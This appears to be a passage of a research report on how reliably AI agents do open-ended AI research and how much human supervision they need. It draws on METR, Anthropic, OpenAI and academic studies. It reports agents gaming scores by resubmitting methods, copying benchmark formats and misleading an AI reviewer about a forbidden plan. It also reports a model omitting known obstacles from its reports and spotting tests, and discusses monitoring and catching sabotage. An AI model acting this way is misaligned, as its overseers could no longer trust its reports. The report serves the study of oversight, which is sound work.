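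In METR's interviews, staff said that research advanced mainly with AI as an assistant and that fully autonomous contributions played a small part, although METR saw signs that these would soon matter more. According to a statement by McCandlish that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, METR concluded that AI cannot yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model. A developer can apparently speed up its research a great deal while people continue to direct it. That weakens the claim that a company must give up control of its research to get much benefit from agents, which is one argument for the delegation premise.

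### How close this is to the scenarios

The delegation premise requires thousands of agents, and Anthropic passed that number by August 2026. Its 30,000 agents are about a seventh of the 200,000 copies of Agent-3 that OpenBrain runs in the scenario in spring 2027. Each copy of Agent-3 is also far more capable than one of Anthropic's agents, so the overall gap is larger. But if the number of agents keeps growing at roughly its 2026 rate, real companies will probably run enough of them for the scenario to work.

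Both companies have handed agents much less authority than work. Agents often choose their own methods, but people still choose the projects and decide which results to trust. The closest match in *AI 2027* is OpenBrain in January 2027, when it has teams of Agent-2 copies. Nothing in the companies' figures resembles the authority Agent-4 has by September of that year.

The weak version of the premise, in which agents handle most of the code but people set the research agenda, is closer to current practice. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's merged code, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they are merged, and the engineer who gave Claude the crashing training jobs also gave it access to the cluster. Anthropic's engineers still direct and review this work, so how close the company is to the weak version depends largely on how carefully they do it.

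The published figures are less informative about supervision. Epoch AI's definition of AL4 requires a person to supervise all the work, but an engineer who reads every line of an agent's code and one who approves it after glancing at the summary would both meet that requirement. Anthropic uses an automated monitor to check every action its agents take. With 30,000 agents working at once, its staff can watch only a small fraction of them live.

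## How reliably agents carry out open-ended research

The most ordinary reason for a company to keep people in charge of its research is that agents may be unreliable. A manager who hands research to an agent gives up some control in exchange for finished work, and that isn't worthwhile if the work is often wrong. How reliable agents are depends heavily on the task. They do best when somebody has already set the goal and a computer can score each attempt, and worst when they have to work out what counts as a good answer.

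### Tasks with an automatic score

With each model release, Anthropic repeats a test in which it gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

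This task lacks most of what makes research difficult. The goal never changes, the timer gives an exact score after every attempt, and the checks reject code that is fast but broken. Bad guesses do little harm as long as one guess works, and Claude never has to decide whether faster code is worth having. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so a 52-fold speed-up shouldn't be expected on a real training run. The comparison between models is more reliable because they all started from the same code.

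In many public tests of AI research, including all those below, a program scores the agent's work. CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic, AI systems managed this about 20% of the time in 2024 and almost always fifteen months later. Newer tests measure whether agents can make improvements as well as reproduce results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including PostTrainBench, in which agents train small language models to answer questions better within a fixed time, and MLS-Bench, in which they try to improve existing machine-learning methods. The company Prime Intellect reported that its agents had beaten the human baseline in a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

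METR tests models on software tasks of many lengths and estimates each model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Anthropic reports that the horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is at the upper end of what its tasks could measure. The horizon used to double about every seven months and has more recently doubled about every four.

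Few managers would leave an agent alone on tasks it fails half the time, so the 80% horizon is a better guide to what a company might delegate. It is shorter than the 50% horizon because models succeed more often on shorter tasks. Anthropic notes that the trend looks the same at 80%, so the tasks agents complete fairly reliably have been getting longer at a similar rate.

### Automated alignment research

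Agents had more freedom in Anthropic's experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, which the company published in April 2026. The question resembles the problem people would face if they had to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The strong model learns from the weak model's imperfect answers. The score measures how far it gets from the weak model's own performance (the floor) towards the performance it would reach with correct answers to learn from (the ceiling):

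share of the gap recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model would get 80% right after training on correct answers. A method that brings the strong model to 70% has recovered half the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% over 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. In the example, the strong model would get about 65% of questions right with the people's method and 79% with the agents'. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but they also had far more time, since two people working full time for a week put in perhaps 80 hours combined. More seriously, the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Agents can tune a method so closely to one set of models and data that it helps little with others.

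*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a larger study, tested for this more thoroughly. It covered ten ways a model can depart from what its developers want, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to retrain a small open model so that it misbehaved less.

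In each round, an agent read a shared survey of the literature and the results so far, chose a method, and wrote it up as a short paper before it had any results. After an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the model, and the agent posted the result for the other four agents to read.

The score for each failure combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. They then took the geometric mean of these shares. Because the geometric mean multiplies the shares together, a method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero, whereas the ordinary average would be 40%. An agent therefore could not score well by fixing one benchmark and neglecting the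 others. The scoring program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing kept their advantage on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced the bad behaviour in almost all of the simulated conversations in the researchers' final audit.

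For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The agents had an advantage in this comparison. Each person submitted an idea without finding out how it scored, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods and kept the best. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine them. They do not treat it as a direct comparison of agents and people. The search costs about $4 an hour per agent for use of the model,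 compared with the $150 an hour they paid the researchers.

They also started 30 runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well, so the agents apparently did not need a person to pick their starting method. But people had already decided which failure to fix and how to measure success, so the agents chose only the method.

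The agents mostly stayed close to the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one basic technique, in which the model learns from better answers it generated itself. Runs that explored a wider range of ideas did not score higher. A patient search through known techniques was enough for this kind of work, but that is little evidence of whether the same agents could manage where the literature offers no obvious technique.

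A smaller test came closer to what a developer would want from automated safety research. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried over 50 solutions and brought the model's audit score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The audit covered only the ten failures, so a model could do well on it and still have faults that nobody had thought to list.

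### Cheating and lucky scores

Agents working towards a score can also cheat to get it. Chen and colleagues used an AI monitor to search the records of all 1,601 methods, and Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In 10, it built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in 8, it tried to mislead the AI reviewer about a forbidden plan. A few cases involved more than one of these. One lucky resubmission reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the methods the study reports came from cheating.

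An agent can exploit noise in the scoring by resubmitting the same method. Suppose a method's true score is 20%, but a single run may score anywhere from 15% to 25%. An agent that runs it ten times and reports the best result will get close to 25% without improving the method. Picking the best of 150 honest attempts inflates the winning score in much the same way. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and their final audit is useful partly because it wasn't used to choose the methods.

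The 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitor recognised. The agents were not trying hard to escape detection, according to Chen and colleagues, and a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring or select only its favourable runs. The same model ran the agents and confirmed the cases, so it may have overlooked the same things they did.

A model's measured time horizon also depends on how evaluators count runs in which it cheated. Suppose an agent passes a long task by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. Counting the run as a success credits the agent with work it did not do. Counting it as a failure may be too harsh, because the agent might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had not existed. Leaving it out makes the sample smaller and biases it towards tasks without shortcuts. The choice matters most for the longest tasks, because there are so few of them that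 a handful of runs can move the estimate.

An agent can also mislead people without breaking any rule. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when it reported on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz has the impression that the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will like but often misjudges what the user wanted. If he is right, the model would be hard to evaluate, because both OpenAI and Anthropic rely on AI graders to measure how agents do on real research.

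### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has measured how often agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. It used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed, according to its September report. In its November update, OpenAI estimates that from March to October 2026, unaided success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

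METR's time horizons would suggest higher figures. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of METR's 12-hour tasks, but months later OpenAI's agents completed about a third of tasks roughly half as long. The two results need not conflict, because the models and the ways of estimating human time were different. Part of the gap probably also comes from differences in the work, since a test task has to include everything the agent needs, whereas a researcher's request may depend on last week's changes to the code or on preferences that nobody wrote down.

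Agents finish more of these tasks when people help. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Success also varies widely by type of work. In the table, the figures for technical questions and for building environments come from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, and the rest come from OpenAI.

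| Task at OpenAI | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

For broader categories, TechRadar gives success rates between August and October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents did worst at building even though programming is supposed to be their strength. Perhaps the classifier was stricter about code, since a program that doesn't run has clearly failed, while a mediocre memo can still be counted as a success.

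OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could bias the trend in either direction. If they learned which tasks agents do well and delegated more of those, success rates would have risen even without better models. If they delegated harder tasks as models got better, the real improvement is larger than the measured one. OpenAI's September analysis also left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. Vague, open-ended requests probably ended that way more often than simple ones, so its success rates may describe clearer tasks best.

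A research project needs many tasks to go right. If a project had six tasks, each with an independent 46% chance of success, and nobody stepped in, all six would succeed about once in a hundred attempts (0.46⁶ ≈ 0.009). At 79% per task, the whole project would succeed about one time in four. Real projects fail less often than this, because agents catch some of their own mistakes and people fix others. Still, compounding failures help explain how a company can depend on agents for single tasks but not trust them with a whole project.

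OpenAI's researchers value the agents highly despite the failures. The company asked 101 of them what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. A researcher who recognises a failed attempt can start another. But TechRadar reports that work that looks finished sometimes contains mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct.

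At Anthropic, Claude succeeded in 76% of the most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In an open-ended session, the problem has no clear specification and the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. Anthropic's example is an upgrade that crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. Nobody knew the cause in advance, but anyone could check whether the jobs had stopped crashing, a kind of test that many research questions don't have.

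A Claude model judged these sessions and counted one as successful if the agent had clearly done what the user asked without needing correction. Users don't correct mistakes they fail to notice, so some of the 76% may have ended in wrong answers that looked right. The figure also doesn't show that Anthropic's agents are better than OpenAI's, because Anthropic counted sessions and sorted them by how open-ended they were, while OpenAI counted tasks and sorted them by length.

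### Choosing the next step

In most of these sessions a person had chosen the problem and could redirect the agent. Anthropic also tried to measure whether Claude would choose a good direction itself. It picked 129 moments from real sessions between January and March 2026 when a researcher investigating an open-ended problem, such as a poor benchmark score, had taken a detour. Several models read the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's idea 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

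The sample was unfair to the researchers because Anthropic had picked moments when they went wrong. To check the judge, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So the judge did not simply favour whatever a model proposed, and the models did much worse when the researcher was on the right track.

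Whether an agent could take over these decisions depends on how often researchers go wrong. If one decision in ten were a detour, a model with these scores would improve on the researcher's choice about 24% of the time (0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%). Unless most of the remaining cases were ties, an agent that made every decision would worsen more decisions than it improved. An agent that only made suggestions could still be valuable, because the researcher could ignore the bad ones. These scores would therefore justify asking agents for advice on research direction, but not yet letting them set it.

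A good next step also doesn't guarantee a good project. Somebody has to notice when a whole line of work is failing, sometimes after days of steps that seemed reasonable, and these excerpts were too short to test that.

### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents entire research projects without a score to improve. Others had previously submitted papers written by agents to blind peer review. For example, one of three papers written by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold of a 2025 conference workshop. But a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes, and reviewers often disagree. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them.

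Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if they were reviewing for the conference. The team calls this a shadow evaluation, and used it because it wanted reviewers who knew the exact question well.

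One project was to find out whether researchers can break down a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights (its internal parameters). The other was to develop a way to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because the data has changed. The detector had to use the inner workings of that type of model and ignore harmless changes.

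Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credit, additional computing credit, internet access and the ability to start subagents. It could ask one subagent to review its draft like a conference referee and could also use three outside AI reviewing tools. The team intervened mainly to fix a software fault, extend the original deadline by a day and ask for a more readable rewrite.

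The original authors rejected both papers. The paper on personality traits scored 2 on a scale from 1 to 6, and the paper on the detector scored 1.

The agents handled the engineering well. They searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and fixed almost every technical problem by themselves. Nine of the eleven collaborators who gave a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not resolve. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

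Problems arose when those ideas ran into difficulty. The agent on the detector project tried six approaches and abandoned them all within the first fourteen hours, usually after small experiments on artificial data. With more than 100 hours left, it stopped looking for a new approach and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Six failed attempts are poor evidence for that claim, and Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called the step "a huge leap" and compared it to proof by example.

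The agent on the personality project had planned about 42 hours of exploration. It got promising early results with one method, dropped the alternatives and stopped exploring after five hours.

The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But it listed serious flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They never started over. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the paper again. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for using the model unspent.

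The agents also lost track of their instructions. They ignored rules about how long to explore, and both of their papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have led to rejection. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that during a project lasting several days, an agent has to keep choosing what to keep in its limited context window, and that these agents chose badly.

The team found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. Subagents did invent or misreport results five times, but the main agent caught the error each time. If anything, the agents gave up their ambitious claims too readily.

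The team repeated the detector project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, and it did not do much better. It improved on the earlier work by finding and using a real dataset in which the data had changed, but its experiments were again too small and contributed nothing new. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly.

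This evidence calls for caution, partly because the study covered only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months developing their own answers, so they may have been harsh on other approaches. Some of them also helped write the study. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who lead the project, are well known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and the team acknowledges that this could have affected the study's design and interpretation. The team tried to limit this by recruiting collaborators with other views and publishing the reviews and records.

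The test also had no human comparison. The original authors had spent months on their papers, and a good researcher with only six days might not have written an acceptable one either. More time might not have helped the agents, though, since they left much of their budget unused and the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of experiments. The agents had to submit a paper whatever happened, so they could not report that they had failed. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since then. OpenAI's success rates on long tasks more than doubled between March and October, so a result from the middle of the year may already be out of date.

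The alignment study and the shadow evaluation both used Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference in models does not explain their different results. In the alignment study, a program quickly scored each attempt, and an agent that chose badly saw a low score and tried something else. The agent also started each round in a fresh session with a short file of notes, so it was less likely to lose track of its instructions or become attached to an early idea. In the shadow evaluation, the agent had to decide for itself whether an approach had failed and whether to start over. Better software around the model might therefore fix some of these problems. However, when Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to redesign that software, its changes did not address the main failures.

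### How much research needs this kind of judgment

Whether these weaknesses would stop a company from delegating research depends on how much of that research is open-ended, which Kirgis and colleagues do not claim to know. Anthropic argues that AI rarely advances through sudden insights and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It says Claude already does this well. If that is right, a company could give agents most of its research and keep a few people to choose the goals.

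In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan expect faster progress on narrow goals with a clear measure, such as making existing models cheaper to run. They doubt that such progress would lead to broad self-improvement. They appeal to Amdahl's law, the principle that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If agents do 80% of a project's work a hundred times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project is about 4.8 times as fast. If they speed up only half of the work by that much, the project is about twice as fast.

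Under both positions, companies have a reason to delegate scored tasks on a large scale, but the positions differ on what happens to the rest of the work. A fivefold gain would be very valuable, but the remaining human work would then take up nearly all of the project's time, so managers would have a strong incentive to delegate that too. With the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested, this would have produced worse research, so a developer that wanted good results would have kept people in charge of direction, whatever it thought about safety.

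This restraint works only if managers can see that the research is poor. The reviewers in the shadow evaluation knew their subject and easily rejected the papers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that some alignment research is much harder to judge, and that agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. This could happen without any sabotage by the agents. A company could conclude from such work that its next model was safe, and give that model more authority because the research had apparently gone well.

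## The human time needed to direct and check agents

An agent that makes mistakes can still be worth using if somebody catches them, but using it then requires that person's time. A company that wants to run thousands of agents has to provide enough people to check their work, leave some of it unchecked, or run fewer agents. How much checking time it needs depends first on how quickly mistakes accumulate as an agent works.

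### How failures build up during a long task

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple model. He assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, with the length of the task measured in the time a person would need for it. If h is the agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

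The horizon then works like a half-life. An agent with a 16-hour horizon completes half of 16-hour tasks, a quarter of 32-hour tasks and an eighth of 48-hour tasks. Ord suggests that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, that failing any one means failing the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The same formula gives the length of task an agent completes with any chosen probability p:

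t = h × log₂(1/p)

An agent with a 16-hour horizon would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person two working days. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 5.2 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists both the 50% and the 80% horizon of each model. It puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at about 3.1 hours, well short of the 5.2 hours that Ord's model predicts. The gap is similar for other AI models. In METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while Ord's model implies that they would be about three times shorter.

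Ord now thinks that the failure rate probably isn't constant. He changed his mind after Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a slightly more flexible curve, the Weibull curve:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

This is Ord's model if k is 1, but if k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. With k at 0.7, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would have an 80% horizon of about 3.2 hours, close to METR's figure. Its 99% horizon would be about 2 minutes, compared with 14 minutes if k were 1. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord warns against relying on such figures, because METR's own curve fits the data about equally well and gives a 99% horizon roughly 20 times as long as Hamilton's.

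A falling failure rate does not by itself show that an agent needs less supervision after its first few hours, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent never fails on half of its tasks and has a 50% chance of failing in each hour of the other half. It completes 75% of one-hour tasks, 62.5% of two-hour tasks and about 56% of three-hour tasks. The failure rate across all tasks falls with time, even though it stays constant within each task.

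Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves cannot distinguish between these explanations and proposes using repeated attempts at the same task instead. In the example, two attempts at the same one-hour task would both succeed 62.5% of the time, as often as a single attempt at a two-hour task. The two numbers match whenever the failure rate within each task is constant. If the failure rate fell during a task, both one-hour attempts would succeed less often than the single two-hour attempt, and if it rose, more often. In METR's older data, Zhao's results count against a constant or falling failure rate for all five frontier models. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The test also relies on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, such as the same mix of easy and hard tasks at every length. Still, a supervisor has no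 good reason to assume that an agent on a hard task becomes less likely to fail after a promising start.

### How long to leave an agent alone

A simple calculation shows what a manager has to balance. Suppose a researcher checks an agent every T hours and each check costs c. The agent makes serious mistakes at a rate of λ per hour, and every hour that a mistake goes unnoticed wastes work worth w. If each check finds any mistake made since the last one, a mistake goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average. The total cost of supervision and mistakes is then

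cost per hour = c/T + λwT/2

More frequent checks increase the first term and reduce the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

T = √(2c / λw)

Under Ord's model, an agent with a 16-hour horizon that works at human speed makes about one serious mistake every 23 hours. If a researcher costs $150 an hour, a ten-minute check costs $25. When an unnoticed mistake wastes $10 an hour, the best interval between checks is roughly 11 hours. When it wastes $1,000 an hour, perhaps because a large training run is using faulty data, the best interval is about one hour.

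The best interval between checks grows only with the square root of an agent's horizon, so checking time falls more slowly than horizons grow. If an agent's horizon becomes four times as long, a manager should leave it alone only twice as long, and each hour of its work still needs half as much checking as before. Companies are also using agents for many more hours. At OpenAI, agents' running time per researcher grew about elevenfold between May and October 2026. If horizons doubled every four months, the best interval grew only about 1.5 times, and proper checking would have taken about seven times as much of each researcher's day. It would have taken even more if horizons on real work grew more slowly. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they did, because the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks rose far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend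 would suggest.

How often an agent needs checking also depends on the task. METR (2026) notes that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer visually than for software tasks, partly because models perceive images poorly. An agent that can safely write code unchecked all morning may need a check after a few minutes of operating a computer visually.

Checks also miss some mistakes. If each check has a 50% chance of catching a mistake, the average mistake goes unnoticed three times as long as it would with perfect checks, and the best interval between checks becomes about 40% shorter. Checking may also get harder for people who have handed over most of their work to agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers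 learned a new programming library. Those who used AI ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs, which are the skills a reviewer needs.

The calculation assumes that a mistake is visible at the next check. This is often true in programming, because faulty code crashes or fails a test, but a wrong research conclusion doesn't make the code crash. For example, if a filter for duplicate web pages also removes half of the mathematics pages, the code still runs, the small trial model scores well on most tests, and five other teams start using the filtered data. The company may notice only when its next main model is weak at mathematics. Bodkin and colleagues point out that flaws in a trained model are expensive to fix, because the company has to retrain the model, and that the company may never detect them.

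An early check would sometimes help a great deal. In the shadow evaluation by Kirgis and colleagues, a researcher who read the detector agent's notes on the second day could have told it to keep looking for a method. But the researcher would have needed to read more than a summary and know the subject well enough to see that the agent's failed attempts proved very little.

Agents' work takes the least human time to check when they write code with good tests, and the most when they interpret results. A company that only wanted to save money would therefore have reason to delegate the coding first and keep people in charge of the conclusions.

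### Reviewers for 30,000 agents

Suppose Anthropic's 30,000 agents ran around the clock in eight-hour runs, and a person spent ten minutes reviewing each run. The agents would complete 90,000 runs a day, which would take 15,000 hours to review. That would occupy 1,875 people for a full eight-hour day, with each person reviewing 48 runs.

| Human review per run | Review hours per day | Full-time reviewers |
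|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1,500 | 188 |
| 10 minutes | 15,000 | 1,875 |
| 30 minutes | 45,000 | 5,625 |
| 1 hour | 90,000 | 11,250 |

These numbers are only illustrative. Agents can run seven days a week, so if people work five, the company would need about 2,600 of them for the ten-minute reviews. People also have to write the requests and answer the agents' questions, and if that took another ten minutes per run, the company would need twice as many people. But some of the 30,000 agents may have been idle, and many may have been subagents, which report to another agent instead of a person. The company would then need far fewer reviewers, but nobody would have reviewed the subagents' work directly.

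The burden looks more manageable for a single researcher. At OpenAI's October average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, spending ten minutes reviewing each run would take a little under an hour a day, which most researchers could fit in. Another elevenfold increase in agent use would raise review time to more than ten hours a day. A researcher who kept sixteen agents running around the clock would already need a full working day to review their runs. So review time probably didn't prevent the average OpenAI researcher from using agents in 2026, but it would soon become a serious constraint if use kept growing at that rate and the company insisted on reviewing every run.

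### Amdahl's law

Review time also limits how much a company can gain from faster agents. The formula behind Amdahl's law gives the size of the limit. Let a project originally take one unit of time, and let agents make a share p of the work s times faster. That share now takes p/s, while the rest still takes 1 − p, so

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If agents make 90% of a project's work 10 times faster, the project takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of its original time and is about 5.3 times faster. The work that people still do rises from a tenth of the project's time to more than half. Even if the agents worked instantly, the project could be at most 10 times faster.

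If checking the agents takes people another tenth of the project's original time, the total rises to 0.29 of the original and the overall speed-up falls to about 3.4. The company could then make the project about 18% faster by buying agents that work twice as fast, or about 50% faster by dropping the checks. As agents get faster, a company gains more from cutting human review and less from improving the agents further.

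The law assumes that the steps happen one after another. In practice, a researcher can supervise a second project while agents work on the first, so a company can run more projects even if none finishes sooner. But each project still needs human hours. If direction and review together take a fifth of the human time that a project once needed, the same staff can handle at most five times as many projects.

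Amdahl's law could also help explain the gap between the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff guessed and the doubling that METR estimated. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. But the staff may have guessed too high, and other limits, such as scarce computing power for experiments, could produce the same gap.

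### What happened to review as output grew

Anthropic writes that human code review became a new bottleneck as its engineers produced more code. Similarly, staff outside engineering who worked with Claude came up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company could pursue. Anthropic responded partly by automating the checking. According to a retrospective test, its automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents before they reached users.

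Bodkin and colleagues collected public remarks by staff at OpenAI and Anthropic that suggest people are reading less of their agents' code. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said Anthropic was at a stage where people manage agents only by exception. He said it was pushing towards the next stage, in which hundreds or thousands of agents run and Claude starts most of them. These are individual impressions, and neither company has published figures on how much of its agents' code people read.

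An ordinary software company provides much better data. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. (A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged.) *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The paper's main estimate, which allows for changes that affected the whole company, is that AI accounted for a 1.46-fold increase.

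The company also had more active developers by then, so its total pull requests roughly tripled. The number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

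The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, but approved about twice as many without comment. So the company got its extra output without more careful human review.

The thinner review did no obvious harm. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. He et al. are cautious about concluding that much of the old review was unnecessary, because these measures miss many defects and do not show how hard the code will be to maintain. The merge rate is especially uninformative when reviewers have become more lenient. The company also makes customer support software, so a serious fault would probably bring complaints, whereas an AI developer that misread an experiment might receive none.

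Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor increased the amount of code they submitted by 183%, while human review comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for code with detectable AI use and to 46% for other code. Reviewers therefore probably wrote roughly as many comments as before, spread over nearly three times as much code. This evidence is only suggestive, because public projects differ from frontier developers in many ways and a reviewer can read code carefully without commenting on it.

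The developers who most need review don't necessarily get it. In the open-source projects studied in *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the codebase got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did.

In both the software company and the open-source projects, human attention stayed roughly constant while output grew. If frontier developers behave the same way, a shortage of reviewers will weaken supervision more than it limits the number of agents.

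### Cheaper ways to check

A company could check a random sample of its agents' runs, judge only the results, or use other AI systems as reviewers. Each of these saves human time because people see less of the work.

Sampling is effective at finding common problems. If a share f of the work is faulty, the chance that n random checks include at least one faulty piece is 1 − (1 − f)^n. Bodkin and colleagues use this formula in their proposal for "comprehension audits", in which independent auditors ask the people responsible for research to explain it without AI assistance. If 25% of projects would fail an audit, 17 audits per quarter have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits.

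Rare problems are much harder to find this way. Suppose one in every 10,000 agent runs contains a serious fault or an act of sabotage, so that 90,000 runs a day would include nine. A company that reviewed 1% of its runs would need only about 19 full-time reviewers, but its daily sample would have less than a 9% chance of including any of the nine. On average, about 100 bad runs would get through before a person looked at one, and that person would still have to recognise the problem. This might be acceptable for ordinary bugs, but much less so for sabotage, where a single successful run could be enough.

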